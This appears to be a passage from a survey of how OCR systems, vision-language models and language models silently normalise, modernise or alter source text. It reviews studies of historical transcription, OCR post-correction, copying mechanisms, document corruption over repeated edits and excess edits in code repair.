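Models that accept a free-form prompt were told to preserve spelling and not to invent missing text, but the subtler errors still occurred. With this prompt, Qwen corrected "avejas" but not "permamentes". This inconsistency is a problem for anyone studying how the typists wrote. An odd spelling in the transcript may well come from the page, but the transcript alone doesn't show which normal spellings are the model's corrections.

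In lists of names, VLMs added people who were not on the page, even where the text was clear. To a language model, a list makes another name likely but gives little information about which one. An added name, like a swapped one, barely changes the CER, but it could link a person to an event they had no part in.

Surya corrected Spanish spelling less often than the other VLMs, but it tended to write English words when the print was ambiguous. Gardella and colleagues suggest that it has a stronger prior towards English. If so, it doesn't make fewer Spanish corrections because it follows the page more closely. DocTR made no spelling corrections, but it sometimes misread misspelled words and so also lost the original spelling. The study gives examples of these errors but doesn't count them, so it can't show how often a researcher would encounter a swapped name.

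### How much a verbatim instruction helps

The DAISY Consortium measured the effect of instructions more directly, by running Gemini with and without an instruction to transcribe character for character. The "two million words" in the test's title is presumably the total across repeated runs, since each comparison covered about 70,000 words of the same report.

The testers first had to discard their reference text, which they had taken from the text layer stored inside the PDF. It differed from Gemini's output in 3.34% of words, mostly because the stored text had faults, such as "COvID" for "COVID" and words that ran together. Gemini had read the printed page correctly in those places. A blind reader who opens the original file with a screen reader hears the faulty text, so Gemini's transcript is a large improvement for that reader.

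Only four real changes remained. Gemini misread the surname Mae, corrected two typing errors in the report ("theme" to "them" and "came" to "come"), and changed the spelling of a proper noun from the Mi'kmaq, an Indigenous people of the region. With the verbatim instruction, it made no changes in one of five runs and one or two in each of the others. The testers conclude that names and places were now safe, but two of the five runs altered the spelling of Mi'kmaq proper nouns, and one of these turned "We'kopekwitk" into "We'rekopekwitk". The instruction worked well for English names but less well for Mi'kmaq names, which Gemini had presumably seen least.

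Repeating a conversion and comparing the results catches some tools' changes and misses others. Marker made the same seven changes in all seven runs, so comparing them would not expose errors such as "dentist". Equalify Reflow, a tool in which Anthropic's Claude edits a first draft against the page image, paraphrased differently each time. One run moved an event from Highway 4 to Highway 2, another changed "firehall" to "firehouse", and one added the verb "frames" to the report's broken sentence "This context the harms caused". Comparing several runs would expose most of these changes. Mistral's "Portuguese" appeared in every run, but not at every mention of Portapique, so the inconsistency within the transcript might have revealed the error.

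### Modernised spelling in eighteenth-century English

Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026), in *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, compared two kinds of neural reader on old English books. TrOCR is a network built for OCR, with an image encoder and a text decoder. The other was the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, a much larger general-purpose model. They fine-tuned both on about 195,000 images of single lines, with transcriptions that kept the original spelling, the joined letters such as æ, and the long s (ſ), an old form of s that looks like an f. They tested them on about 10,000 lines from other books:

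| Scans | TrOCR, CER | Qwen, CER | TrOCR, WER | Qwen, WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.05% | 0.60% | 3.89% | 2.48% |
| Colour | 0.82% | 0.50% | 3.40% | 2.25% |
| Black and white | 1.46% | 0.77% | 4.75% | 2.87% |

Qwen was more accurate throughout, and its lead in CER was widest on the poorer black-and-white scans, where a prior should help most.

The models also made different kinds of changes, although they normalised about equally often overall when the long s was excluded. Both split joined letters, writing "Caesar" for "Cæsar" and "Aetius" for "Ætius". This is a typographic convention, and an editor can decide once for a whole book whether it matters. Qwen also modernised spelling, turning "Antient history" into "Ancient history" and "imploy their thoughts" into "employ their thoughts". These changes remove evidence of how people wrote, and Qwen made them even though its training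 transcriptions had kept the old forms. Vesalainen and colleagues also list "phænomena" becoming "phaenomena" as a spelling change, but only the joined letter differs.

Some of Qwen's substitutions changed the meaning. "Rigorously enforced" became "merely enforced", and "Groans of the Britains" became "Gentleman of the Britains". Other substitutions probably arose because the test didn't show Qwen the whole page. In "tarded not the execution", the first word is presumably the end of "retarded", broken across two lines. Qwen saw only the second line and wrote "seemed not the execution".

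TrOCR stayed closer to the letter shapes. It wrote "ſummened" for "ſummoned", a wrong word that a proofreader or a spelling checker could find. But its errors spread further along the line. In one index entry, "lords of, see Lords" came out as "jects of, see hards". Qwen's errors were usually confined to a word or two, as when "revolting barons" became "revolted barons", though it once dropped the opening of a line. Some of TrOCR's errors may come from its image processing, which squeezes every line into a fixed size and can distort long ones.

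The contrast between garbled and plausible errors is weaker than these examples suggest. A substantial share of both models' errors were real words, and neither model's share was clearly higher. Karamolegkou and colleagues found a sharper contrast on Greek and Arabic print, where VLMs and older recognisers differed clearly in their errors but not in overall accuracy.

### Old letters that the page does not contain

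Some models make old spelling more archaic, although a prior towards common words should pull it towards modern spelling. Levchenko (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, gave 12 models 1,029 pages from 428 Russian books of the later eighteenth century. Peter the Great's printing reform at the start of that century had dropped several letters of the older Church Slavonic alphabet, and the models put some of them back. GPT-4o inserted obsolete letters in 59% of the files, an error Levchenko calls over-historicization.

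The models tended to insert the medieval letter little yus in the endings of reflexive verbs and omega in prepositions and prefixes, so they had evidently learned where these letters belong in older texts. Levchenko attributes this to training data that mixes Russian from many periods without dates, so that rare old letters become a general sign of "old text". On this account the prior depends on context. The look of the page, and perhaps the prompt's request to preserve "Old Russian orthography", make an old text seem likely, and the model then expects letters from the wrong century. Faded ink and stains may add to the effect, since a model can mistake a speck for an accent.

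The same models also lost old letters that were on the page. Claude 3.5 preserved the letter yat, which Russian kept until 1918, in 77% of cases, and Gemini 2.0 preserved it in 89%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model, had a character error rate of 3.36% but got 9.83% of the period's characteristic letters wrong. Claude 3.7 and Qwen2.5-VL inserted few obsolete letters, so the tendency to insert them varies between model families.

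More specific prompts had mixed results. A Russian prompt that described the period's spelling and listed which Church Slavonic letters not to expect lowered the CER of several models by up to two percentage points. An English prompt that gave the book's details and a list of special letters sometimes raised it. *CHURRO* (2025), which presents a VLM trained for historical documents, reports adding old characters to the prompt for the opposite reason, because most VLMs had tried to convert the text to modern English letters.

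A TrOCR model fine-tuned on part of Levchenko's collection had a CER of 1.83%, about half that of the best general model. Levchenko treats this as an upper bound on accuracy. A person made the reference transcriptions by correcting that model's output, which could favour it slightly. Tesseract's CER on a sample of the pages was 21.55%, so a library without the means to train its own model would do far better with Gemini than with Tesseract.

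### Correcting OCR output without the page

Libraries have run millions of pages through older OCR programs and usually can't afford to process them again, so many researchers have used language models to correct the existing text. As with speech transcripts, the model normally receives only the text.

In *Post-correction of Historical Text Transcripts with Large Language Models* (2024), Boros, Ehrmann and colleagues tried several models and prompts on historical collections in several languages. They found that even GPT-4 was not effective, and in many cases the corrected text was worse than the original transcript. Jonathan Bourne's 2024 study reduced character errors in historical English by more than 60% at best. In a third 2024 study, cited in *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026), Llama 2 models trained for the task removed 54.5% of the character errors in nineteenth-century British newspapers.

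Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues (2025), in *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents*, show how two competent studies can reach opposite conclusions. They tested seven models on eighteenth-century English books and on Finnish newspapers from 1836 to 1918. The original OCR text had a CER of about 7% in English and 9% in Finnish. The table gives the average reduction in CER, so a negative figure means that correction added errors:

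| Model and scoring | English | Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, old letter forms ignored | 58.1% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o, old letter forms counted | 34.9% | −10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, old letter forms ignored | 38.7% | −47.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B, old letter forms ignored | 35.6% | −19.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, old letter forms ignored | −14.9% | −76.5% |

The first two rows are scores for the same GPT-4o output. For the first, Kanerva and colleagues treated the long s as an ordinary s, and the old Finnish "w" as the modern "v", because these differences don't affect the meaning. For the second, writing the modern letter counted as an error. GPT-4o modernised so many letters that its Finnish output was better than the original under the first rule and worse under the second. The open models did badly in Finnish under both rules, which is unsurprising because none of them officially supports the language.

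Llama models add comments to their corrections, such as a list of the errors they have fixed. When Kanerva and colleagues scored the raw output of Llama 3.1 70B with these comments left in, the result was a 53.6% deterioration instead of a 38.7% improvement. The models also needed enough context, and did worse on passages of 50 to 100 words than on passages of 200 or more. When they corrected consecutive passages separately, they did worse at the start of the second because they could not see what came before.

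The damage is easiest to see in individual words. In *Comparing OCR Pipelines for Folkloristic Text Digitization*, Machidon and Machidon (2025) used GPT-4 to correct Tesseract's output for Slovene texts. On a children's magazine in modern type, GPT-4 repaired broken lines and punctuation without changing the wording. In folklore, it replaced the dialect word *storjice* ("stories") with the standard *zgodbe*. In a note about a storyteller from Rezija, a valley in Italy, Tesseract misread "Reziji" as "neziji", and GPT-4 changed this to "Medžiji". Tesseract's version was closer to the correct name, and its missing capital letter might have prompted someone to check. The vision-language model olmOCR, which read the page image directly, got "Reziji" right but changed "Stolvizza", the Italian name of the storyteller's village, to "Stolvisca".

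Levchenko found that text-only correction always made the Russian transcripts worse, and that when the models also had the image, they in effect transcribed the page again. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026), every pipeline's output had more errors after a language model corrected it. But in *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026), correction greatly reduced the errors in text from old newspapers, and the best combination reached a character error rate of 1.53%. Smaller models tended to add text.

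*ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) compares systems from four teams on English, French and German newspapers and books. The uncorrected text had an error rate of 2.26%, by a measure close to character error rate. The winning system, from the French national library and the company Mistral, lowered it to 0.50%. Its preference score, the share of passages that improved minus the share that got worse, was 0.90, so at most 5% of passages got worse.

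The winning model had a prior that fitted the material because, before teaching it to correct OCR errors, the team had trained it further on about 80 billion tokens of pre-1900 documents, along with other text. A second step checked the output for invented text, missing text and overcorrection, and had the model try again when it found any. This cut the share of suspicious corrections from 42% to 6%. When a correction changed more than 15% of the characters, the system passed the document to a larger model.

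Other results in the competition show the risk of correcting text that is already good. On the cleanest German pages, the best system lowered the error rate only from 0.40% to 0.29%. On French, a general Qwen model without special training improved many more passages than it damaged, but raised the overall error rate from 1.76% to 1.85%, so it must have damaged some passages badly. Ray Smith's simulations showed the same pattern in 2011.

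Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, describe a more conservative corrector, OCRonos, which they built on a Llama model to clean old public-domain texts for training language models. They say it is generally faithful and rarely rewrites correct words. On text too badly damaged for strict correction, it can act as a "synthetic rewriting tool" and produce a plausible passage instead. A readable invented passage may be better training data than garbled text, but a historian would need to know which passages the tool had rewritten. Models trained on text cleaned this way could also become more prone to normalising.

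### Searchable text or a faithful copy

Most people use a digital archive by searching for words, and the competition's scoring reflects this. It ignores capitals and punctuation, and its reference texts replace the long s with an ordinary one, since search engines often make similar changes. The organisers therefore describe the gains as better searchability, not as the restoration of a faithful text.

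The main argument for accepting a strong prior is how much it improves search. If names were misread as often as other words on the median Uruguayan page, an exact search for a surname with 1,000 mentions would miss about 250 of them in DocTR's transcript and about 50 in Qwen's. Greater accuracy also matters to scholars who care about spelling. Vesalainen and colleagues argue that when editors understand and monitor the risks of normalisation, the much lower error rates of VLMs "may outweigh their disadvantages even in editorially demanding contexts". By their figures, an editor would have to find and fix about 250 wrong words in every 10,000 with Qwen, compared with 390 with TrOCR.

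Gardella and colleagues reply that historians and archivists may prefer a transcript with small recognition errors to one that silently reinterprets its source. For names, the argument is strong even if search is the only goal. A fuzzy search, which accepts spellings that differ by a letter or two, can still find a surname that DocTR has garbled, but not one that a model has replaced with a different surname. A search for the replacement surname also returns a page where it never appeared. A garbled name also gives readers a reason to check the scan, which a plausible wrong name does not. A blind reader who relies on the converted text may have no practical way to check the scan.

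The strength of the reply depends on how many names each system garbles and how many it replaces, which the Uruguayan study doesn't report. If replacements are very rare, a researcher who wants every mention of a person would still find more of them with Qwen. A human rights court, which needs each mention to be right, might reasonably decide against Qwen on the same numbers. Gardella and colleagues propose marking the names, dates and identifiers in test documents and scoring them separately, which would supply the missing figures.

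Old spelling is easier to settle because an archive can keep both versions. A program can change "Antient" to "Ancient" for the search index while the archive displays the original. The change can't be reversed without the page, because the modernized text doesn't show which spelling the printer used. An archive that can make only one transcription therefore loses less by making the faithful one, provided it is accurate enough to search.

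## Language models that copy and edit text, 2022 to 2026

When a language model copies or edits a text, its prompt contains the source as exact characters. Blur, noise and accents therefore can't cause errors, and any unrequested change comes from the model. Such changes are rare in short copies, as in the typed version of Kawakatsu and Ishiyama's false sums. They become more common as documents get longer, as the correct output gets less likely, and when the user asks for an edit as well as a copy.

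### How a transformer copies

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built around attention. To choose the next token (a word or a piece of one), a transformer scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.

To copy, the model has to find its place in the source and write whatever comes next there. The best-understood mechanism for this uses attention heads that researchers call induction heads. Take the name "Michaella", which Marker changed to "Michaela", and suppose that the tokens are "Mich", "ael" and "la", while "Michaela" ends in "a" instead:

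1. As the model reads the source, an early attention head records at each token which token came before it. The position of "la" now carries the information that it follows "ael".
2. When the model has written "Mich" and "ael", a later head searches the earlier text for a token that follows "ael", and finds "la".
3. That head raises the score of "la" as the next token.

Other parts of the network raise the scores of tokens that usually come next in ordinary text, where "Michaela" is far more common than "Michaella". The scores behave like logarithms, so adding them multiplies the odds, much as in Bayes' rule. If copying favours "la" by 10,000 to 1 and ordinary statistics favour "a" by 50 to 1, the combined odds favour "la" by 200 to 1. A model that always writes the most probable token will copy the name correctly, but one that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities will get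 it wrong about once in 200 times. After one mistake, the model's own output contains "Michaela", which the induction heads can then copy.

A rare name usually takes several tokens, and the model has to get every one right. Small risks also add up over a long text. If a model copies each token correctly 99.99% of the time, it will copy a document of 7,000 tokens (about 5,000 words) without error only about half the time.

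Repetitive text causes a different problem, because a model searching for an earlier match finds too many. A string of 3,000 identical letters, one of the cases in *Copying Under Repetition* (2026), has no landmarks, so a model has to keep count. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus on 1,000-letter strings. Each string repeated a block of four to ten a's and b's, with between 2% and 30% of the letters flipped at random. A flipped letter violates the model's expectations, as a misspelling in an English sentence does, but here those expectations come from the prompt rather than from training.

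Language models are also good at understanding misspelled input, which works against exact copying. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identified neurons and attention heads that recover the intended word from a typo. These also handle grammar and word forms in general, so switching them off would probably damage more than the model's tendency to correct typos.

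At the extreme, a model can't repeat a string at all. Developers fix the list of tokens before they train the model, sometimes using a different collection of text. If a string is common in that collection but almost absent from the training text, it can get its own token that the model hardly ever sees in training. In early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found many such tokens in OpenAI's GPT models. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. When they asked a model to repeat it, the model answered "distribute". The prompt contained the exact string, but the model had never learned a useful vector for its token, so it had almost nothing to copy. A rare surname is usually safer because it is split into several familiar tokens.

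### Repeating a sentence without correcting it

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners, chosen from 99 submissions. One winner, Resisting Correction, has 7,344 examples. Each prompt contains an instruction to repeat the input, two sentences repeated correctly, and a final sentence with something unusual in it, such as a typo or one changed word in a famous quotation. For the sentence "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions," the test compares the probabilities the model gives to "prios" and "priors" as the word after "follow".

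Small models usually preferred the unusual word, and larger ones failed more often. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models have stronger expectations about which sentences are likely and so rely less on the prompt. Accuracy fell more steeply with size in two series of models that had extra training to follow instructions or act as assistants, even though the instruction was simply to repeat the text.

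Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the same tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. On Resisting Correction, accuracy fell and then partly recovered:

| PaLM parameters (billions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.6% |
| 8 | 72.8% |
| 62 | 76.7% |
| 540 | 82.7% |

Wei and colleagues' explanation for U-shaped curves doesn't fit Resisting Correction. They guess that these curves arise when a task contains an easier "distractor" task. Small models can do neither and score at chance, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large ones do the real task. But the smallest model scored 92.6% on Resisting Correction, where guessing between two words gives 50%. It seems more likely that models learn to copy early, while their knowledge of how sentences normally read keeps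 growing. The largest models may then get better at following the instruction over that knowledge, but even the 540-billion-parameter model scored ten points below the smallest.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 on the same task with different amounts of reasoning, and all three did better when they reasoned for longer. Results were mixed on a related task that asks for an altered version of a well-known saying, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". The two OpenAI models improved with longer reasoning, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it.

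This contrasts with the results for misspelled signs in SceneFaith, where the reasoning versions of two Qwen models restored the normal spelling more often than the plain versions. A model reasoning about typed text can repeatedly compare "prios" with the source, but a model reasoning about a photograph may be working only from its first, uncertain reading, which makes the usual spelling look like a sensible correction.

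### Accuracy depends on how likely the answer is

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested whether a prior affects tasks that have exactly one right answer. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to do tasks such as reversing lists of words and decoding messages in rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The correct answers had three levels of probability. The most probable were sentences from a news site. For the middle level, a program replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length. For the least probable, it also shuffled the words, producing lines like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

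The next year, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show …*, repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. The table compares the most and least probable answers:

| Task | Model | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list of words | GPT-4 | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding a cipher | GPT-4 | 51% | 13% |
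| Decoding a cipher | o1 | 92% | 47% |

When a coded message read "Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", GPT-4 decoded it as "Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users". Asked to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it in a scrambled sentence that began "It few with", it wrote "It flew with a few kinds" and continued with a sentence of its own. GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, so trouble with letters did not cause these errors.

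McCoy and colleagues explain the pattern with Bayes' rule. Only one message can produce a given ciphertext, so every other message should have a likelihood of zero, and the prior shouldn't matter. But a network only estimates the likelihood. If it gives "Annabeth" even a small likelihood, a large enough prior can lead it to output that name. The same reasoning applies to copying, where the model's estimate is much better but still not perfect.

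Unfamiliar input could be a second cause, because a model has had less practice with rare words. McCoy and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 encode sentences into rot-13, which put the unusual text in the input. GPT-4's accuracy was 21% for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. The probability of the output affected accuracy more than the probability of the input did.

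In tests of o1, reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. The model beat earlier models by a wide margin on many tasks, but its accuracy on improbable messages was about half that on probable ones. It also used more reasoning tokens on the improbable messages. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the prior could enter while the model writes its reasoning, or when it selects the line of reasoning with the most plausible answer from several candidates.

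### Copying a text while adding tags

Some jobs require a model to reproduce a text in full and add something to it. Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them*, had models copy essays and insert tags around each claim and each supporting reason. The essays came from a website where people post their writing for feedback. They used fairly small open models so that they could train them for the task, and told them not to alter the text. Then they sorted every departure from the original. These are the shares of the text after training:

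| Model | Copied exactly | Different word, word form or spelling | Inserted or deleted words | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 99.77% | 0.07% | 0.03% | 0.14% |
| OPT (6.7 billion) | 99.11% | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.72% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 92.10% | 0.43% | 1.37% | 6.10% |

A prior override would normally fall in the column for different words, forms and spellings. That column holds about 5% of Llama's alterations, 11% of OPT's and 30% of GPT-2's, and some of these probably have other causes. The remaining alterations are mostly generation failures, such as badly formed tags and text that stops early. Elguendouze and colleagues traced some of these failures to their own settings, including one that forbids the model to repeat a sequence of words, which can prevent exact copying.

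Even at a rate of 0.43%, Llama would replace about four tokens in a 1,000-token essay with a different word, form or spelling. A teacher marking the essay or a researcher studying learners' English would lose some of the original wording they wanted. Llama is also the newest of the three models and the best at the main task, finding the arguments, but that skill didn't make its copying more faithful.

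Without training in copying, the models preserved between 3% and 60% of the text, depending on the model, the collection and whether the prompt included an example. These models are far behind the best systems of 2026, so the figures are little evidence of how a frontier model would perform. They show how much a model can improve at copying when it is trained to copy.

### Correcting grammar and nothing else

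Unlike copying, grammar correction requires a model to decide what counts as a mistake. Overcorrection means changing text that is already correct. Researchers measure it with precision, the share of a system's changes that are right, alongside recall, the share of real errors the system fixes.

Suppose an essay has 20 errors. A cautious corrector makes 12 changes, and 10 of them are right, so its precision is 83% and its recall 50%. An eager one makes 36 changes, of which 18 are right, for a precision of 50% and a recall of 90%. The usual way to combine the two figures, the F₁ score, puts the eager corrector slightly ahead, at 0.64 against 0.63. The 2014 shared task of the CoNLL conference, whose test set became a standard one, adopted a version that gives precision more weight:

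F₀.₅ = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

Under this formula, the cautious corrector scores 0.74 and the eager one 0.55. The formula penalizes wrong corrections more than missed errors, on the reasoning that writers mind them more.

These scores depend on the corrections in the reference text. Most test collections contain minimal edits, the smallest changes that make a sentence grammatical. A fluency edit rewrites the sentence as a native speaker might put it. For "I have big interest for music", a minimal edit gives "I have a big interest in music", while a fluency edit might give "I love music". Both are good English, but scoring against a minimal reference counts the second as several wrong changes. The JFLEG collection, published in 2017, has fluent references instead. GPT-4 set a record on it in 2023, but that year's GPT models scored below specialised systems on tests with minimal references.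 So part of what looks like overcorrection comes from models making fluency edits where the test expects minimal ones, and a low precision score doesn't show how much.

Some damage also doesn't lower precision. Many speakers of African American English say "he be working" to mean that he usually works, not that he is working now. A corrector that writes "he is working" changes the meaning, but a reference in standard English would probably contain the same change, so the error would raise the score. GPT-4 made the same kind of change when it replaced the Slovene dialect word *storjice* with the standard *zgodbe*, which would be right in a schoolbook but wrong in a folklore archive. Altered names are a little easier to detect, because no reference would normally change a correctly spelled surname, but a few of them barely affect the totals, as with word error rate.

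### What twenty edits do to a document

People now give language models whole documents to edit, often without checking every line that comes back. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how the content changes over a series of edits. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens from 52 kinds of work, including accounting, genealogy, recipes and music notation.

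Checking edits by hand would be expensive, so the researchers use round trips. In the accounting example, the model must first split a charity's ledger into separate files by expense category, then, in a new session, merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. A program written for each kind of document then extracts its contents, such as a recipe's ingredients and steps, and scores how much of the original survived. It ignores differences that don't matter, such as 0.2 kg in place of 200 g.

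Ten round trips in a row make 20 edits. These are the scores for six of the 19 models:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The three best models lost a quarter of the content on average. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly. Progress was also fast, since GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are 16 months apart. Models released since the April 2026 study presumably do better still.

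The losses slow down over time. GPT-5.4 scored 71.5% after ten round trips, but it would have scored 56% if it had lost 5.7% on every trip. This is partly because most documents had fewer than ten different tasks, so some tasks were repeated. When Laban and colleagues repeated a single task ten times, the final scores were about 20 points higher than with a mixture of tasks, so a new kind of edit does more harm than repeating an earlier one.

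As models improve, less of the damage they do to documents is deletion and more is corruption, meaning content that is present but wrong. Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting the items in each document. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 90 and scores 60%, 10 points of the loss are deletion and the other 30 are corruption. Deletion made up 70 to 73% of the damage for the weak models GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22 to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Corruption is harder to notice, because a ledger with altered entries isn't visibly shorter. The count understates deletion somewhat, because a model that drops one entry and invents another leaves the total unchanged. A separate analysis that labelled individual failures found a narrower range of 28% to 43% deletion, depending on the model.

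Laban and colleagues didn't directly measure how much of the altered content came from prior override. Their labels for it include invented text, arithmetic errors, duplicated or reordered passages, broken syntax and changed structure, but none describes the replacement of an unusual word with a more common one. The size of the individual losses suggests that such replacements account for little of the total. Documents typically came through a round trip either nearly intact or badly damaged, and at least 80% of every model's loss came from round trips that lowered the score by 10 points or more. One changed surname would rarely lower it that much.

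Some evidence is consistent with learned priors overriding the source text. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, repetitive and highly structured documents were preserved better than those with a varied vocabulary and little repetition, which is where rare strings occur. But those documents differ in other ways too, and many of the tasks require sorting, classification or arithmetic, which can cause errors for other reasons. The programs that score the documents may also miss modernised spellings, so the low share of prior override depends partly on what they count. For someone editing a family tree, a few silently changed names could matter more than a missing section, which they would notice.

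Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools to read and write files and run code, and all four did worse than without the tools, by 6 points on average. Such tools should help by letting a model change only the relevant lines, but these models often rewrote whole files. GPT-5.4 used code for 45% of its edits and lost 3 points, while GPT-4.1 used code for 10% and lost 9. The setup was basic, and the tasks were chosen so that a short program couldn't do them alone.

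### Repairing code without rewriting it

DELEGATE-52 can't distinguish a botched edit from an unrequested change, because it measures only the result of a round trip. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) could measure unrequested changes because they introduced the errors themselves. They added one or two small bugs to each of 400 short, working Python functions and asked models to fix them. The smallest correct repair undoes the bugs, which in half the cases means changing one token.

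In one example, a function needed a change to a single line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, with checks on the input and handling for missing values. Both versions passed the same five tests. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues counted the token edits between two versions of a function and divided by the length of the longer one:

excess edit = distance(model's repair, buggy code) − distance(smallest repair, buggy code)

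If a bug in a 100-token function can be fixed by changing one token and the model changes 20, the excess is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. The average over 50 combinations of frontier model and settings was 0.195, so models typically changed about a fifth of a function beyond what it needed to pass the tests. Some large changes were legitimate alternatives, but human reviewers who examined 100 of the most heavily edited repairs judged 82% of the clear cases to contain unnecessary edits.

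A model's accuracy did not indicate how much unnecessary editing it did. GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting fixed 82.3% of the bugs, but its excess edit was more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7, whose repairs were both accurate and small. Reasoning made edits smaller in some models and larger in others. Among the Qwen2.5-Coder models, the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. Bugs in slices, the Python notation for taking part of a list, were the easiest to fix, at 87.4%, but led to the most rewriting, with an excess of 0.353. Zhu and colleagues think that such a bug makes a model more likely to treat the code around it as wrong too.

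They then added a clause to the request: "but keep as much of the original code as possible". It reduced the excess in all 50 combinations:

| Models | Plain request | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, average | 0.195 | 0.131 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 0.299 | 0.159 |
| Smaller open models, average | 0.176 | 0.121 |

When asked for restraint, the models also fixed a larger share of the bugs, up 2.3 percentage points for the frontier models and 4 for the smaller ones. The complexity they added to the code fell by 26.6%, on a measure that counts branches and nesting.

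When asked to leave the code alone, the models made about a third fewer excess changes, which shows they were able to copy that code all along. Those changes evidently came from how the models interpreted "fix and complete my function", which they took to include rewriting the function to look like typical well-made code. Some users would welcome this normalisation. The other two-thirds of the excess changes remained. Some of these are valid alternative repairs, but a person who needs the original preserved can't rely on the instruction alone. Gemini's verbatim transcripts of the Nova Scotia report also improved on request but still altered some Mi'kmaq names.

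Training reduced the excess further. Zhu and colleagues first trained a model on examples of minimal repairs, but it learned the kinds of bugs in the examples and did poorly on others. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it the answers, generalized better. The model trained this way fixed 78.2% of bugs of kinds outside its training, with an excess of 0.050, and kept its general coding ability.

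## Which of the older remedies carry over

When speech recognisers had separate acoustic and language models, engineers could add names to a word list, lower the language model's weight or let the recogniser mark a gap. Foundation models have no separate parts to adjust in this way, but most of the old remedies have a counterpart that changes the prompt, the scores at each output step, the permitted output or the training.

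### Lists of names in the prompt

A glossary in the prompt is the modern version of a contact list. Prefix-tree biasing adds a fixed bonus to every listed word, whereas a prompt only adds text to the model's input. How much that text affects the output depends on the model's training.

*No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* tested this in Dialog Scribe, a working service that transcribes oral-history interviews. Its one operator had attached context to nearly every recording: the speakers' names, a line of biography and a list of 34 local places, people and railway terms. The researchers sent 19 cassette sides, recorded in Alaska in the 1970s and 1980s, to OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without this context. With gpt-4o-transcribe, the median change in word error rate was 0.6 points for the worse, with a 95% interval from −1.1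 to +1.0. The share of proper nouns it got right didn't improve either.

A later analysis scored the listed words separately:

| Words | gpt-4o-transcribe, no context → full context | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no context → full context |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | 23.7% → 22.0% | 24.4% → 25.8% |
| All others | 34.9% → 35.1% | 36.3% → 41.0% |

The benefit for gpt-4o-transcribe was clearer on complete listed phrases such as "White Pass", where the error rate fell from 29.0% to 23.0%. Those phrases make up 1.2% of the text, so this lowers overall WER by about 0.07 points. With the context, the model produced 75 more correct mentions of listed terms, but also 30 more mentions than the speakers had made.

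Gemini's results are harder to interpret. On the worst tapes it repeated one passage over and over, and the context changed which tapes this happened on. The speakers said "Whitehorse" 121 times, and Gemini wrote it 25 times without the context and 98 times with it, but its mentions of "Bennett" fell from 12 to 2.

The gains are much smaller than those a dynamic vocabulary brought to Whisper. Poor audio is probably part of the reason, since even the better system got about a third of all words wrong on these tapes. A list can make a system more likely to choose a name that the recording supports, but it can't make up for missing sound.

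Prompts also work less well with long word lists, as *How to Recognize New Words* found with speech LLMs, but training can help. *RLBR* (2026) started from Phi-4-Multimodal, a speech LLM that handled lists of 100 words well but did worse on longer ones because it had seen few in training. Fine-tuning on examples with lists improved its results. Reinforcement learning with a reward for listed words then cut the error rate on those words by a further 28% to 44% in relative terms.

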